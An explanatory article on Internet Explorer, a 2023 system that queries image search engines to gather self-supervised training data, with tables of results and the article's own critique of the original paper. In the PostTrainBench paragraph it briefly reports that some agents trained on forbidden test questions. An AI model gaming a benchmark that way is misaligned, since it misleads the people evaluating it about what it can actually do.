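# Internet Explorer: Deepak Pathak and colleagues' agent that gathers its own training data online

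## What does it mean for a model to gather its own training data online?

Internet Explorer is a machine-learning system that finds its own training images on the web. The user supplies a small set of unlabelled images, the target dataset, such as photos of flowers or of cats and dogs. The system sends text queries to an image search engine, trains a neural network on the results, and chooses its next queries based on how closely those results resemble the target images. Alexander Li, Ellis Brown and Deepak Pathak of Carnegie Mellon University built it with Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. It is unrelated to Microsoft's old browser of the same name. Li, Brown and colleagues (2023) report in *Internet Explorer* that for each target dataset the system ran for 30 to 40 hours on a desktop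 computer with one graphics card, made more than 10,000 queries and downloaded over a million images.

Most people who need an image model for some task instead download a network already trained on a large general collection (pre-training) and continue training it on their own small dataset (fine-tuning). For years the large collection was usually ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs that people had sorted into categories. By 2023 people were more likely to start from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP is the main point of comparison in the Internet Explorer experiments.

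A pre-trained network is useful for its representation of images, the list of numbers, also called features, into which it turns a picture. In a good representation, two photographs of beagles get similar lists and a Siamese cat gets a different one, so even a very simple classifier can tell beagles from Siamese cats. A network can learn such a representation from human labels or through self-supervised learning, which makes a training task out of the data itself. In the version that Internet Explorer uses, the training program crops and alters one photograph in two ways, then adjusts the network so that the two versions get similar lists and other photographs get different ones. This needs no labels, which suits web images because search results are noisy and the query is an unreliable label for the pictures it returns.

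Internet Explorer borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions in an environment, receives observations, and learns from a numerical reward which actions to repeat. A game-playing program, for example, presses buttons, receives the screen image and collects points. Internet Explorer's actions are text queries, its observations are the search results, and its reward is a score for how closely the images resemble the target. Li and colleagues present this as an analogy. They take from it the problem of exploration, where the goal may be clear but the actions that lead to it can only be found by trial. Pathak knew this problem from earlier work on agents that reward themselves for exploring.

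### The complaint about static datasets

A pre-trained model can only be as broad and as recent as its training data, and Li and colleagues think existing datasets fall short on both. The largest datasets have grown from ImageNet's 1.2 million images to the 5 billion in LAION-5B, a public set of pictures and captions from the web, but people upload billions of new photographs every day. Datasets also go out of date. The ImageNet pictures gathered before 2007 include no iPhones, because Apple had not yet released one, so a network can't learn from them what an iPhone looks like.

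Li and colleagues also doubt that one general model can suit any future task, including ones nobody has thought of yet, in a changing world. They add that trying to build one takes more and more computing power, beyond the reach of most people. They would instead start from the task and train a small model for it on whatever the web currently holds about it. Since nobody can download the whole web or train on all of it, they see the main problem as how to search it.

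The objection to generality is stronger than the objection to staleness. Crawling the web again fixes staleness, and everyone can use the new crawl. The experiments also didn't include anything like the iPhone case, since all seven target datasets consist of pictures older than CLIP. Generality is a harder problem because someone who has to tell hundreds of bird species apart gets little from most of five billion assorted pictures, and would probably gain more from a few thousand extra pictures of birds.

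### Four ways to take data from the web

Researchers collected training data from the web long before 2023. Their methods differ in who chooses the data and in whether anything learned during collection can change that choice.

The most common method is to crawl the web once and train on the result, as with LAION-5B. This is expensive, and most of the data is irrelevant to any given task. DINOv2, a vision model from 2023, reduces the waste by automatically keeping only the most relevant images from a crawl. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this works well. But the selection happens only once, so it can't use what the network learns later.

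Another option is to send a fixed list of queries to a search engine. In 2005 Fergus and colleagues built a training set from Google's image results for the names of known classes. Li and colleagues object that a single round of results is noisy, and that the list limits the collection to terms somebody knew beforehand. Still, the approach can work well when the class names are known. *From Categories to Classifiers* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) revived it for classifiers that must keep learning new classes. Whenever new class names arrive, the program sends each one to four search engines with a clarifying word attached, since "snapdragon" alone can bring up computer chips. The resulting training sets were 15 to 50 times as large as hand-labelled ones, and simple classifiers did better with them on all five test collections. On aircraft types, accuracy was 57.5%, compared with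 38.5% for the hand-labelled set. Most of the improvement came from the number of images. When Prabhu and colleagues kept only the top 10 or 20 per engine and class, accuracy fell 10 to 20% below what the hand-labelled sets gave. Internet Explorer can use class names too, but it can also run on the pictures alone.

Two earlier projects, NELL and NEIL, collect data continually. NELL (2010) extracts statements from web pages to learn concepts and the relations between them, and people occasionally correct what it has learned. NEIL (2013) searches Google for images of the things in NELL's dictionary and learns what they look like. Both aim to build general common-sense knowledge, and neither directs its collection towards the data a particular task needs. Li and colleagues say this makes learning slow and its benefit to any given task uncertain.

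Internet Explorer also keeps collecting images, but it does so for a target dataset and revises its queries as it goes. If a search for one dog breed returns pictures close to the target, it becomes more likely to search for other breeds. A 2021 method by Jiang and colleagues had a similar aim but searched a fixed dataset instead of the live web.

Internet Explorer differs from active learning, an older field in which a program also chooses its data. In active learning, a researcher has a fixed set of unlabelled examples and a limited budget for labelling them, so the program picks the examples whose labels would be most useful. Internet Explorer keeps adding new examples to its set and requests no labels, even for the target dataset.

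### Later systems

Much of the newer work trains language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating a browser or a computer. These agents learn from records of tasks done well, which they usually have to produce themselves because they cannot simply download them.

Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, do this on live websites with a pipeline called InSTA. It starts with the million highest-ranking sites in a public map of the web's links. A language model rejects 85% of them as unsafe or unsuitable and writes a task, such as finding a recipe, for each of the remaining 150,000. An agent attempts the task in a browser, and a language model then reads the record of the attempt and estimates the probability that it succeeded. Trabucco and colleagues keep an attempt for training only if the judging model is fully confident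 that it succeeded and that the agent was on the right track. The attempt must also include at least three actions and encounter no server error, captcha or block. The judge was fully confident of success on 16.7% of the tasks, and 7,463 attempts passed every filter.

The quality of the training data depends heavily on that judge. In a comparison with human verdicts, about 87% of the attempts it confidently called successes were successes, so some failures enter the training data as examples to imitate. The data helps most where human examples are scarce. Adding InSTA's data raised accuracy on the Mind2Web benchmark by a relative 89.5% when there were 32 human actions to learn from, and by 12.1% when there were 256. The paper also reports a relative gain of 156.3% on more varied websites, but that test consists of 500 attempts that the same pipeline had produced and approved, which favours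 agents trained on InSTA data.

*Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) covers far fewer sites but explores them more thoroughly. It treats a website as a graph, with pages as nodes and the agent's routes between them as edges, and keeps a list of pages the agent has found but not yet explored. For each page on the list, language-model agents propose tasks, and a strong model tries each task up to three times. If a judging model accepts an attempt, the system keeps the task in the dataset, has cheaper models attempt it too, and adds any new pages to the list. Because the agent can start directly from a page it has already found, even weak models produce usable records. The training data again consists of attempts that a model judged successful, 9,504 out of 26,749. They raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WebArena, a benchmark of everyday web tasks, from about 8% to 21.7%.

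Go-Browse is only loosely "online", though. WebArena consists of five self-hosted copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, and Gandhi and Neubig gathered their data on those same copies. On a second benchmark, with 136 live websites, their model did worse, but still better than one trained on data from an earlier exploration method. *BrowserForge* (2026) divides the work the same way on the open web, with one agent proposing a task for a page and another carrying it out, and runs hundreds of browsers at once.

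Other recent agents look for existing data to serve a stated task, which is closer to Internet Explorer's purpose. *DatasetAgent* (2025) describes a group of agents that assemble and label an image dataset to a user's written request. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Improvement*, search Hugging Face, a large public repository of datasets and models, for datasets that match a request and meet conditions such as the licence. A language model turns the request into a search plan. Ordinary code then runs the search and discards datasets that clearly break a condition, and a language model ranks the rest and can trigger revisions to the plan. The user's written request therefore defines what counts as good data. Chen and colleagues tested the results by training only after the search, so the test did not influence it. Their system's top five datasets gave better accuracy than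 other systems' choices in mathematics, code and medicine.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small language model, a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. The agent must find data and train the model to score as high as possible on the benchmark, and the score is the only measure of whether the data is good. Some agents trained on the test questions, although the rules forbid it. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had trained for general use. By November 2026, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, had measured 36.4% for an agent running on a DeepSeek model. They had downloaded many suitable datasets in advance, so their figure reflects the agent's ability to choose data and train on it more than its ability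 to find data.

*DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not cite Internet Explorer but comes closest to it in form. Its agent searches the web for datasets that suit a task, cleans and combines them, trains a model on them and uses the model's score to guide the next search. Du and colleagues hold the training method fixed so that only the data can affect the score, and they raised one small model's average on the seven PostTrainBench tests from 8.5% to 31.2%. It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from the searching. In a separate trial on ten machine-learning tasks, the full system reached gold-medal level on eight, compared with seven without the search for outside data and two without its memory of earlier attempts.

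DataMaster measures a dataset's value by training on it, which takes about 50 minutes per trial on average. Internet Explorer downloads roughly 25,000 images in every round, far too many to retrain a network for each, so it uses a faster substitute, the image's resemblance to the target dataset.

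## How does Internet Explorer decide what to search for and what to learn from?

Internet Explorer works in rounds, about 40 in a full run. In each round, it searches Google Images with 256 queries, downloads up to 100 pictures per query, and then updates the odds of choosing each possible query. The process is easiest to follow when the target dataset is Oxford-IIIT Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds, because Li and colleagues recorded how the odds shifted for cats, for dogs and for everything else.

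Before the first search, Li and colleagues train the network, a standard mid-sized image network called ResNet-50, for 100 passes over ImageNet and then on the target images. This starting checkpoint produces the first round's scores, so it affects the search as well as the final accuracy.

### Writing the queries

A query consists of a concept and, in the full version of the system, a descriptor. The concepts are the 146,347 nouns in WordNet, a database of English that arranges words by meaning. Many are useless for finding photographs. Li and colleagues print a random sample that includes "acidosis", "chump change" and "San Joaquin River". In the first round, every concept has the same chance of being chosen. Because 82 concepts are kinds of cat and 246 are kinds of dog, 256 random draws include an average of 0.6 cat or dog concepts, and more than half the time they include none.

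The descriptors come from GPT-J, a free language model with 6 billion parameters. The program gives GPT-J a question about words that describe the concept, followed by four sample sentences that call the concept frail, red, humongous and tall, and has it complete a fifth. The program cuts the answer off at the first comma or full stop and puts it in front of the concept. For "labrador retriever", the answers include "brown", "sturdy" and "a strong runner", but also the single word "a" and, incorrectly, "long-haired". The descriptors are still useful because Google returns much the same 100 pictures for the same query, so a second search for "labrador retriever" adds few new pictures unless the wording changes.

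### Training on the results

In each round, the program trains on all the new images it downloads, including the bad ones. It mixes these roughly 25,000 images with twice as many older ones, drawn from the target dataset and from the images it kept in earlier rounds, and makes ten passes over the mixture.

The training method is MoCo-v3, which Chen, Xie and He (2021) introduced in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*. One network, the encoder f_q, turns the first of a photograph's two altered crops into a list of numbers, q. A second network, f_k, turns the other crop into a list k⁺ and does the same for crops of all the other photographs in the batch, which gives the lists k⁻. Training then lowers this loss:

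L = −log ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) )

The product q·k measures how similar two lists are. Since the program scales every list to length 1, the product is the cosine of the angle between them and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The temperature τ sets how much differences in similarity affect the loss, and Li and colleagues leave it at 1. The loss falls as q·k⁺ rises or as any q·k⁻ falls. MoCo-v3 also computes the loss with the two crops swapped and adds the two losses.

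Only f_q learns directly from the loss. After each training step, the program moves f_k slightly towards f_q, so f_k is a moving average of f_q's recent versions. In a test on a different type of network, Chen and colleagues found that this averaging raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Unlike f_k, f_q has a final stage called the prediction head.

Li and colleagues describe the two encoders the other way round, with the prediction head on f_k and f_q as the moving average. Brown (2023) repeats this in his master's thesis, *Online Representation Learning on the Open Web*. It must be a slip, because both also describe f_q as the encoder that training adjusts to reduce the loss. Li and colleagues compute the relevance reward with f_k, so it is unclear whether they use the moving average or the network that learns directly. The difference is probably small, because at their settings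 the average reaches back about 670 training steps, and a full round has around 3,400.

### Scoring the images

To measure an image's resemblance to the target dataset, the current network turns a downloaded image y and all the target images into lists of numbers, and the program finds the 15 target images xᵢ that are most similar to y. The relevance reward is the average of those 15 similarities:

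r(y) = (1/15) Σ cos( f(xᵢ), f(y) )

A downloaded photograph of a beagle gets a high reward on Pets because the dataset has many beagles and similar hounds. The earlier method by Jiang and colleagues used only the nearest image. Li and colleagues found that one odd picture in the target dataset could then lead to many irrelevant downloads, and that averaging over the 15 nearest images did better in their tests.

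Li and colleagues expect resemblance to track usefulness because of how the loss is calculated. Every other photograph in the batch adds a term exp(q·k⁻/τ) to the denominator, and the term is larger if that photograph resembles the one behind q. The network can only separate such a photograph, called a "hard negative", from the one behind q by picking up finer differences, so they expect it to learn the most from hard negatives. They train in batches of 224. As a made-up example, suppose q has a similarity of 0.9 to its match. If its similarity to each of the other 223 photographs is 0, the loss is about 4.5. If that similarity is 0.5, the loss is about 5.0.

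This argument is sensible but has gaps. At a temperature of 1, a photograph at similarity 0.5 has only about 1.6 times the influence of one at similarity 0. At 0.2, the value Chen and colleagues use for vision transformers, it would have 12 times the influence. The loss also treats every other photograph as a mismatch, so training pushes a downloaded photograph of a beagle away from the beagles in the target dataset, although classifying breeds requires them to be close together. And a near copy of a target photograph would get a high reward while adding almost nothing new. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether resemblance is a good enough substitute.

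At the end of each round, the program keeps the better half of the new images, up to 12,800, for later rounds, even if most of them are poor. In the first round on Pets, Li and colleagues saw mostly useless pictures, such as graphics and screenshots, so most of what the program kept from that round must have been junk. Their algorithm has no step for removing it later.

The image rewards are also used to score each concept. According to Li and colleagues, the score is the average reward of the ten best images that the query returned. The pseudocode in Brown's thesis averages the rewards of all the images, which could give quite different results. Suppose a search for "boxer" returns 90 pictures of athletes with a reward of 0.2 and ten pictures of dogs with a reward of 0.8. The ten best average 0.8, and all 100 average 0.26. Using the ten best makes more sense with a noisy search engine, since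 the program will discard many of the athletes anyway.

### Predicting scores for untried concepts

After the first round, the system has scores for at most 256 of the 146,347 concepts. To extend a good result for one dog breed to the others, it uses a sentence-embedding model to measure how close two concepts are in meaning. The model is a network that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program gives the model each noun with a broader term and the WordNet definition. For example, "Chihuahua" comes with "toy dog" and a description of the breed. The definition distinguishes the dog called a boxer from the athlete, but the program doesn't send it to the search engine.

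Gaussian process regression then estimates the missing scores. It treats the scores of all concepts as one joint normal distribution, in which concepts with similar embeddings tend to have similar scores. For two embeddings eᵢ and eⱼ, the covariance is exp(−‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖²/2), which is 1 if they coincide and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. Li and colleagues omit the square from the formula, but they call it the default RBF kernel, which has one. Given the scores so far, the regression produces a mean for each untried concept, which is the best estimate of its score, and a standard deviation, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. In the slides for his thesis defence, Brown calls this "prospecting". Geologists call the regression method kriging and use it to estimate how much ore lies between a few boreholes.

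The system ranks an untried concept by the mean of its predicted score plus the standard deviation. Suppose "lynx" has a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, while "accordion", which is far from anything searched so far, has 0.50 and 0.20. "Accordion" ranks higher, at 0.70 against 0.65. Searching for it will probably find nothing useful for Pets, but it will lower the uncertainty about accordions and other musical instruments, so they will drop down the ranking. If the system used the mean alone, it could find some dogs early, keep searching for more of them and take a long time to reach anything else of value.

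Brown reports that the system drops this bonus for uncertainty after ten rounds, when it switches to ridge regression, a simple linear model that predicts only the mean. The Gaussian process had become too slow to fit after every round, and he argues that there was less need to explore by then. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process does rise steeply with the number of data points, but it is hard to see why this was a problem so early. Brown puts the number of data points at about 256,000, but that is the number of images. With one score per concept, ten rounds give at most 2,560 points, which is manageable.

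The network that produces the scores also keeps changing. Brown's slides describe this as an advantage because a better representation gives a better reward, which leads to better images. But the published algorithm saves each concept's score and doesn't rescore old downloads, so the regression combines scores from different versions of the network.

### Setting the odds

The system draws concepts at random, with better odds for higher scores, because searching only for the highest-ranking concepts would make it depend entirely on its early predictions. The usual way to do this is with a softmax, which makes the probability of a concept with score r proportional to exp(r/τ), where τ is a temperature separate from the one in the loss. Li and colleagues set τ so that the best concept is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be drawn as the worst.

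That spreads searches far too evenly across the 146,347 concepts. If the top 1,000 concepts were each 20 times as likely as every other concept, they would still get only 12% of the searches. Brown puts their actual share without any correction at about 0.1%, but this can't be right, because even a uniform draw would give them 0.7%. In any case, most searches would go to concepts unrelated to pets. Raising the ratio is also difficult, because the search can then easily get stuck on a handful of concepts.

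Li and colleagues solve this by sorting the concepts into three tiers and fixing each tier's share of the searches. The softmax determines only how likely each concept is to be chosen within its tier.

| Rank of concept | Share of searches | Searches per round | Average wait for one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 250 | 80% | about 205 | 1.2 rounds |
| 251 to 1,000 | 10% | about 26 | 29 rounds |
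| 1,001 to 146,347 | 10% | about 26 | 5,700 rounds |

The top tier suits Pets well because its 250 places can hold most of the 328 cat and dog concepts. A concept that stays there for a whole run is picked about 30 times, so the system needs new descriptors for it. After the switch to ridge regression, only the bottom tier still guarantees exploration, and it provides only about 1,000 searches in 40 rounds for more than 145,000 concepts.

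The system starts with a large advantage if the user knows the class names. It embeds these names in the same way, using Wikipedia summaries as definitions, and keeps only the tenth of the vocabulary closest to them in meaning. Half of all searches then use the class names, and the other half use concepts drawn by the method above.

On Pets, the system needed only a few rounds to find relevant concepts without any class names. For the first two rounds, the predicted scores for cats, dogs and unrelated concepts were about the same on average. The system first searched for a dog in round 2, and the predicted scores for dogs and for wild canines such as wolves then rose quickly. By round 3, most of the downloaded pictures were relevant. The same rise happened with cats after the first cat search in round 4. Wolves and lions ended up with higher predicted scores than unrelated concepts, but much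 lower than dogs and cats.

### How much does the prediction save?

Li and colleagues also prove a lemma about the number of searches that prediction can save. Suppose that n concepts include c clusters of s relevant concepts each, such as one cluster of dogs and one of cats. A system without prediction draws concepts at random, and may draw the same one twice, until it has found every relevant concept. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which somebody buys random packets until they have a complete set of cards. The first relevant concept takes n/(cs) draws on average, the second takes n/(cs − 1), and the last takes n. The total is

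T_base = n · H(cs)

where H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Now suppose that finding one relevant concept reveals the rest of its cluster. The system then needs only one hit per cluster, and the expected number of draws falls to

T_GPR = (n/s) · H(c)

For Pets, Li and colleagues use n = 150,000 concepts and c = 2 clusters of s = 150. H(300) is about 6.28 and H(2) is 1.5, so the expected number of draws falls from about 942,000 to 1,500, by a factor of about 628.

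The exact ratio is s · H(cs)/H(c), which Li and colleagues shorten to s log s. For Pets, the short formula gives 752, which is fairly close. It is less accurate with many clusters. For 100 clusters of 100 concepts, it gives 461, while the exact ratio is 189.

The lemma assumes that each search shows with certainty whether a concept is relevant, and that finding one relevant concept identifies the rest of its cluster without error. In the real system, scores are noisy and predictions are graded. The lemma also assumes that the clusters are separate and equal in size. With the actual counts of 82 cats and 246 dogs, the same reasoning gives about 1,930 draws instead of 1,500.

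The baseline also makes the saving look larger than it is, because most of the 942,000 draws repeat concepts that the system has already tried. Going down the list once would take at most 150,000 searches, which reduces the advantage to a factor of about 100. That is still about 15 times as many searches as Internet Explorer makes in a whole run, so the system needs some way to predict which concepts are worth trying.

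Li and colleagues compare the figure of 1,500 with their Pets run, where they say discovering both cats and dogs took 9 rounds of 256 queries, or 1,792 in total. But 9 rounds make 2,304 queries, and 1,792 is the total for seven. They also report that the first cat search came in round 4, which would be after roughly 1,000 to 1,300 queries. All of these numbers are of the same order as 1,500. But the number of queries needed to hit a rare cluster by chance varies by about as much as its average, so a rough match in one run is only weak support for the lemma.

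## How much did the web search improve the model, and why?

Li and colleagues tested Internet Explorer on seven target datasets. Four require fine distinctions within one kind of thing: Birdsnap (500 bird species), Flowers-102, Food101 and Pets (37 breeds). VOC2007 contains everyday photographs, each of which can show several of 20 kinds of object. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and FMoW contains satellite images. The team ran the agent separately for each dataset, on a single RTX 3090 graphics card.

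The scores below come from a linear probe. Li and colleagues freeze the trained network, use the target dataset's labels to train a linear classifier on its representations, and measure the classifier's accuracy on test images. The network learns without labels, but labels may have influenced which version of it they scored. In his thesis, Brown writes that they picked the round with the best accuracy on labelled validation images. A user with no labels would have to pick a round some other way, such as taking the last one.

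| Accuracy (%) | Birdsnap | Flowers | Food | Pets | VOC2007 | ImageNet-100 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 57.1 | 96.0 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 89.3 | 44.9 |
| Starting checkpoint | 39.9 | 94.6 | 78.3 | 85.3 | 58.0 | 84.7 | 52.5 |
| **Without class names** | | | | | | | |
| Random search | 39.6 | 95.3 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 70.2 | 85.7 | 54.3 |
| Learned search | 43.4 | 97.1 | 80.5 | 86.8 | 68.5 | 86.2 | – |
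| Learned search and descriptors | 54.4 | 98.4 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 86.4 | 54.1 |
| **With class names** | | | | | | | |
| Class names only | 47.1 | 96.3 | 80.9 | 85.7 | 61.8 | 85.7 | 53.5 |
| Names and random related concepts | 49.9 | 98.0 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 67.5 | 86.3 | 54.1 |
| Names and learned search | 52.0 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 87.3 | 70.3 | 86.4 | – |
| Names, learned search and descriptors | 62.8 | 99.1 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 | 54.5 |

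These figures are from the final version of the paper. The project website and Brown's slides still show older, lower figures for the satellite images, such as 37.5% for CLIP and 50.6% for the full method with class names.

### Does it match or beat CLIP?

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that Internet Explorer "outperforms or matches" CLIP. With class names, the full method beats CLIP on four of the seven datasets. Without them, it beats CLIP on three, because it falls 2.7 points short on Birdsnap. CLIP leads on Food, ImageNet-100 and VOC2007 in both cases, and the gap of about 7 points on VOC2007 is hard to call a match.

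The web search contributed little to the win over CLIP on satellite images, because the starting checkpoint was already 7.6 points ahead before the first search. A network trained on ImageNet alone scored 40.8%. Training on the satellite images themselves added 11.7 points, and the web search then added at most 2.0. Similarly, on Flowers the target images added 11.4 points and the web at most 4.5. The search helped most clearly on Birdsnap, where it added 22.9 points after the target images had added 13.1.

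Li and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on top of the released CLIP network, while their own network had also trained on the target images. The comparison would have been fairer if they had first given CLIP some self-supervised training on the same images. That might have changed the result on Flowers and Pets, where the final margins are about 2 to 3 points.

They also chose a small CLIP built on a ResNet-50, as their own network was. That makes sense for comparing training data, but a user who wanted the highest accuracy would download a different CLIP. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), OpenAI's paper on CLIP, the best version was a larger vision transformer that reached the top score, within the margin of error, on 21 of 27 datasets.

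Li and colleagues call CLIP an "oracle" because its training data probably covers every query that Internet Explorer could make. They say the data includes up to 20,000 search results for each WordNet noun. But CLIP's 400 million training images came from roughly 500,000 queries, an average of only 800 images per query. Internet Explorer can collect far more than that for a dog breed that keeps scoring well, so CLIP was trained on a wider range of images, but not necessarily on more images of that breed.

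The 22-point gain on VOC2007 was partly due to a weak starting checkpoint. For VOC2007 and ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues skipped the initial training on ImageNet, because ImageNet is so similar to both that it would have hidden the effect of the search. Almost any photographs would have improved the resulting VOC2007 checkpoint, and random searches alone added 12.2 points.

Internet Explorer used about 3.1% of the computing power that CLIP did, slightly more than the 2.5% Li and colleagues report. Their table lists 84 GPU-hours for the starting checkpoint and 40 for the search, a total of 124, compared with 4,000 for CLIP. Brown's slides give a 32-fold saving, which agrees with the 3.1% figure.

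The comparison also counts only one task, although CLIP can be used for many. Of the 124 hours, the 72 spent on ImageNet can be shared between tasks, but each new target dataset needs another 52. After about 75 datasets, the total would exceed the computing time used to train CLIP. And since OpenAI has already trained and released CLIP, a user who only wants a good classifier can choose between downloading it and spending a couple of days on computing.

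### Relevance or variety?

Unlike a random search, Internet Explorer learns which concepts to search for and adds descriptors to vary the results. The runs in the table let readers separate the effects of these two differences on six of the datasets.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Birdsnap | Flowers | Food | Pets | VOC2007 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without class names** | | | | | | |
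| Learned instead of random search | +3.8 | +1.8 | +3.5 | +1.2 | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| Adding descriptors | +11.0 | +1.3 | +1.7 | +2.8 | +11.6 | +0.2 |
| **With class names** | | | | | | |
| Learned instead of random search | +2.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Adding descriptors | +10.8 | +1.5 | +3.4 | +3.5 | +9.3 | +0.7 |

The learned search is the more elaborate part of the system, but in most cases it contributes less than the descriptors. When the system is given class names, the learned search adds almost nothing on four of the six datasets. One reason is that the random search in those runs was already good, since it drew only on the tenth of the vocabulary closest in meaning to the class names.

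But the first row probably understates the value of relevance, because the learned search likely found far fewer distinct images than the random one. About 10,000 random draws from 146,347 concepts give around 9,700 different concepts, and so close to a million different pictures. The learned search keeps returning to its 250 favourite concepts, and without descriptors it gets much the same pictures each time. If those 250 never changed, some 8,000 searches would bring in only about 25,000 different pictures. They do change during a run, so the real number must be higher, but Li and colleagues don't report it. The learned search still did better on five of six datasets. It did worse on VOC2007, where the network had seen the fewest pictures beforehand and had the most to gain from quantity.

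The runs that searched only for class names fit this explanation. VOC2007 has 20 classes, so those searches can't have found many more than 2,000 different pictures. They added 3.8 points, compared with 12.2 for random search. Searching for the 37 class names in Pets added 0.4 points, and searching for the 500 in Birdsnap added 7.2.

Descriptors would then help mainly by letting the system return to a good concept without getting the same pictures again. They would do little for a random search, which seldom repeats a concept. Li and colleagues could have checked this with a random search that used descriptors, but their main tests don't include one, or a search for class names with descriptors and no learning. The second omission matters more in practice, because a user who knows the class names could set up such a search in an afternoon. Prabhu and colleagues later got good results from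 little more than class names and a clarifying word.

Only the satellite experiment gave every method the same descriptors, which makes it the only direct test of the learned search. Li and colleagues wrote the descriptors by hand, after some trial and error, with phrases such as "a satellite photo of" and "NASA imagery of". The learned search showed no benefit, with random search scoring 54.3% and the full method without class names 54.1%. Once the phrase guarantees a satellite image, the concept after it, such as a tennis court, seems to matter little. Li and colleagues concede that WordNet suits this dataset poorly, so it is a hard test for the learned search.

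### Other search engines

Google Images ranks its results using captions, surrounding text, links, clicks and the content of the images. A system that trains on the top 100 results therefore benefits from a lot of human judgement, even if nobody labels anything for it. To find out how much this matters, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on three datasets with Flickr and with their own search engine, which covers about 600 million English-captioned images from LAION-5B. Their engine compares the query only with the captions and returns the images with the 100 closest captions.

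| Accuracy (%) | Flowers | Food | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 94.6 | 78.3 | 85.3 |
| **Google** | | | |
| Random search | 95.3 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| Full method, no class names | 98.4 | 81.2 | 87.3 |
| Full method, class names | 99.1 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| **Flickr** | | | |
| Random search | 95.2 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| Full method, no class names | 98.1 | 80.3 | 88.4 |
| Full method, class names | 99.0 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
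| **LAION** | | | |
| Random search | 94.8 | 80.2 | 85.1 |
| Full method, no class names | 94.6 | 80.9 | 85.9 |
| Full method, class names | 95.8 | 81.0 | 86.7 |

With class names, the full method improved on the starting checkpoint whichever engine it used, but it gained only 1.2 to 2.7 points with LAION, compared with 4.5 to 6.3 with Google. Some of this gap must come from LAION's smaller pool of images, and some from its lack of ranking. Li and colleagues write that Internet Explorer "consistently" beat random search on LAION, but on Flowers without class names it stayed at its starting score of 94.6%, while random search reached 94.8%.

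Food is unusual because random Google searches made the network worse, which Li and colleagues blame on watermarks, text in the images and overly photogenic pictures. Random searches on Flickr and LAION improved it. As a result, the full method beat random search without class names by over 4 points on Google but by less than 1 on Flickr and LAION. Some of the learned search's benefit on Google may come from avoiding pictures that make the network worse.

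Two of the Google figures also disagree with the main results. They are 81.2% for Food and 87.3% for Pets here, but 82.2% and 89.6% in the main results without class names. The lower figures match the main results for class names and learned search without descriptors, so somebody may have copied the wrong row. If so, Google was also the best engine on Pets, as Li and colleagues say, although the printed figures put Flickr first.

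### Searching with pictures instead of words

Internet Explorer searches with text, although searching with the target images themselves is a more obvious way to find similar pictures. Li and colleagues argue that image search requires a network that already represents such images well, and Internet Explorer is meant for cases where none exists. For example, a text search can find pictures of a new phone by their captions before any vision model has learned to recognise it. Commercial image-to-image search can also cost thousands of dollars at this scale.

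Pathak and colleagues used a large CLIP model to find the nearest neighbours of every target image in LAION-5B. This gave them a million pictures in all, or roughly 270 for each training photograph in Pets. They trained a network on an equal mix of these and the target images, with the same settings as Internet Explorer. This time they measured accuracy by nearest neighbours, a quicker test in which each test image gets the most common label among the training images most similar to it.

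Internet Explorer did better than image search on all three datasets, with 98.8% against 96.6% on Flowers, 87.0% against 81.6% on Pets and 76.1% against 67.8% on VOC2007. Li and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that image search found pictures too similar to the target images to teach the network anything new, while text search found fresh ones. The relevance reward also favours near copies, so the system may avoid collecting them only because text search matches images less closely.

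Li and colleagues say that both methods drew on LAION-5B, but the score of 98.8% looks much more like one of their Google runs. In their search-engine test, the best LAION run reached only 95.8% on Flowers and 86.7% on Pets, even with a linear probe, which usually gives higher scores than nearest neighbours. If the 98.8% did come from Google, the comparison mixes the effect of searching with words with the effect of using Google, and we can't conclude from it that words are better. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

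### Did it find the test images?

The pictures in all of these datasets may still be online, so a program that searches for similar ones could find the test images themselves. Li and colleagues checked five of the seven datasets with image hashing, which gives each picture a short fingerprint. They counted the test images whose fingerprints matched a training or downloaded image.

The overlap with the test set was worst on Birdsnap with class names, where the search found 56 test images that were not already in the training set, or 3.0% of the test set. It found 22 on Pets (0.6%), 22 on Flowers (0.4%), and one each on Food and VOC2007. Li and colleagues reply that this is far too little to explain the gains, and that the network never saw these images' labels. They also consider it a good sign that the search found them, because no picture could be more relevant than one from the dataset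 itself.

The first part of the reply is sound. Even if every leaked Birdsnap image had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the leak would account for 3 of the 22.9 points, and the full method would still beat CLIP. The same is true on Flowers and Pets. Hashing can miss cropped or edited copies, as well as other photographs of the same bird taken the same afternoon, so the true overlap may be somewhat larger.

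### Gaps in the evidence

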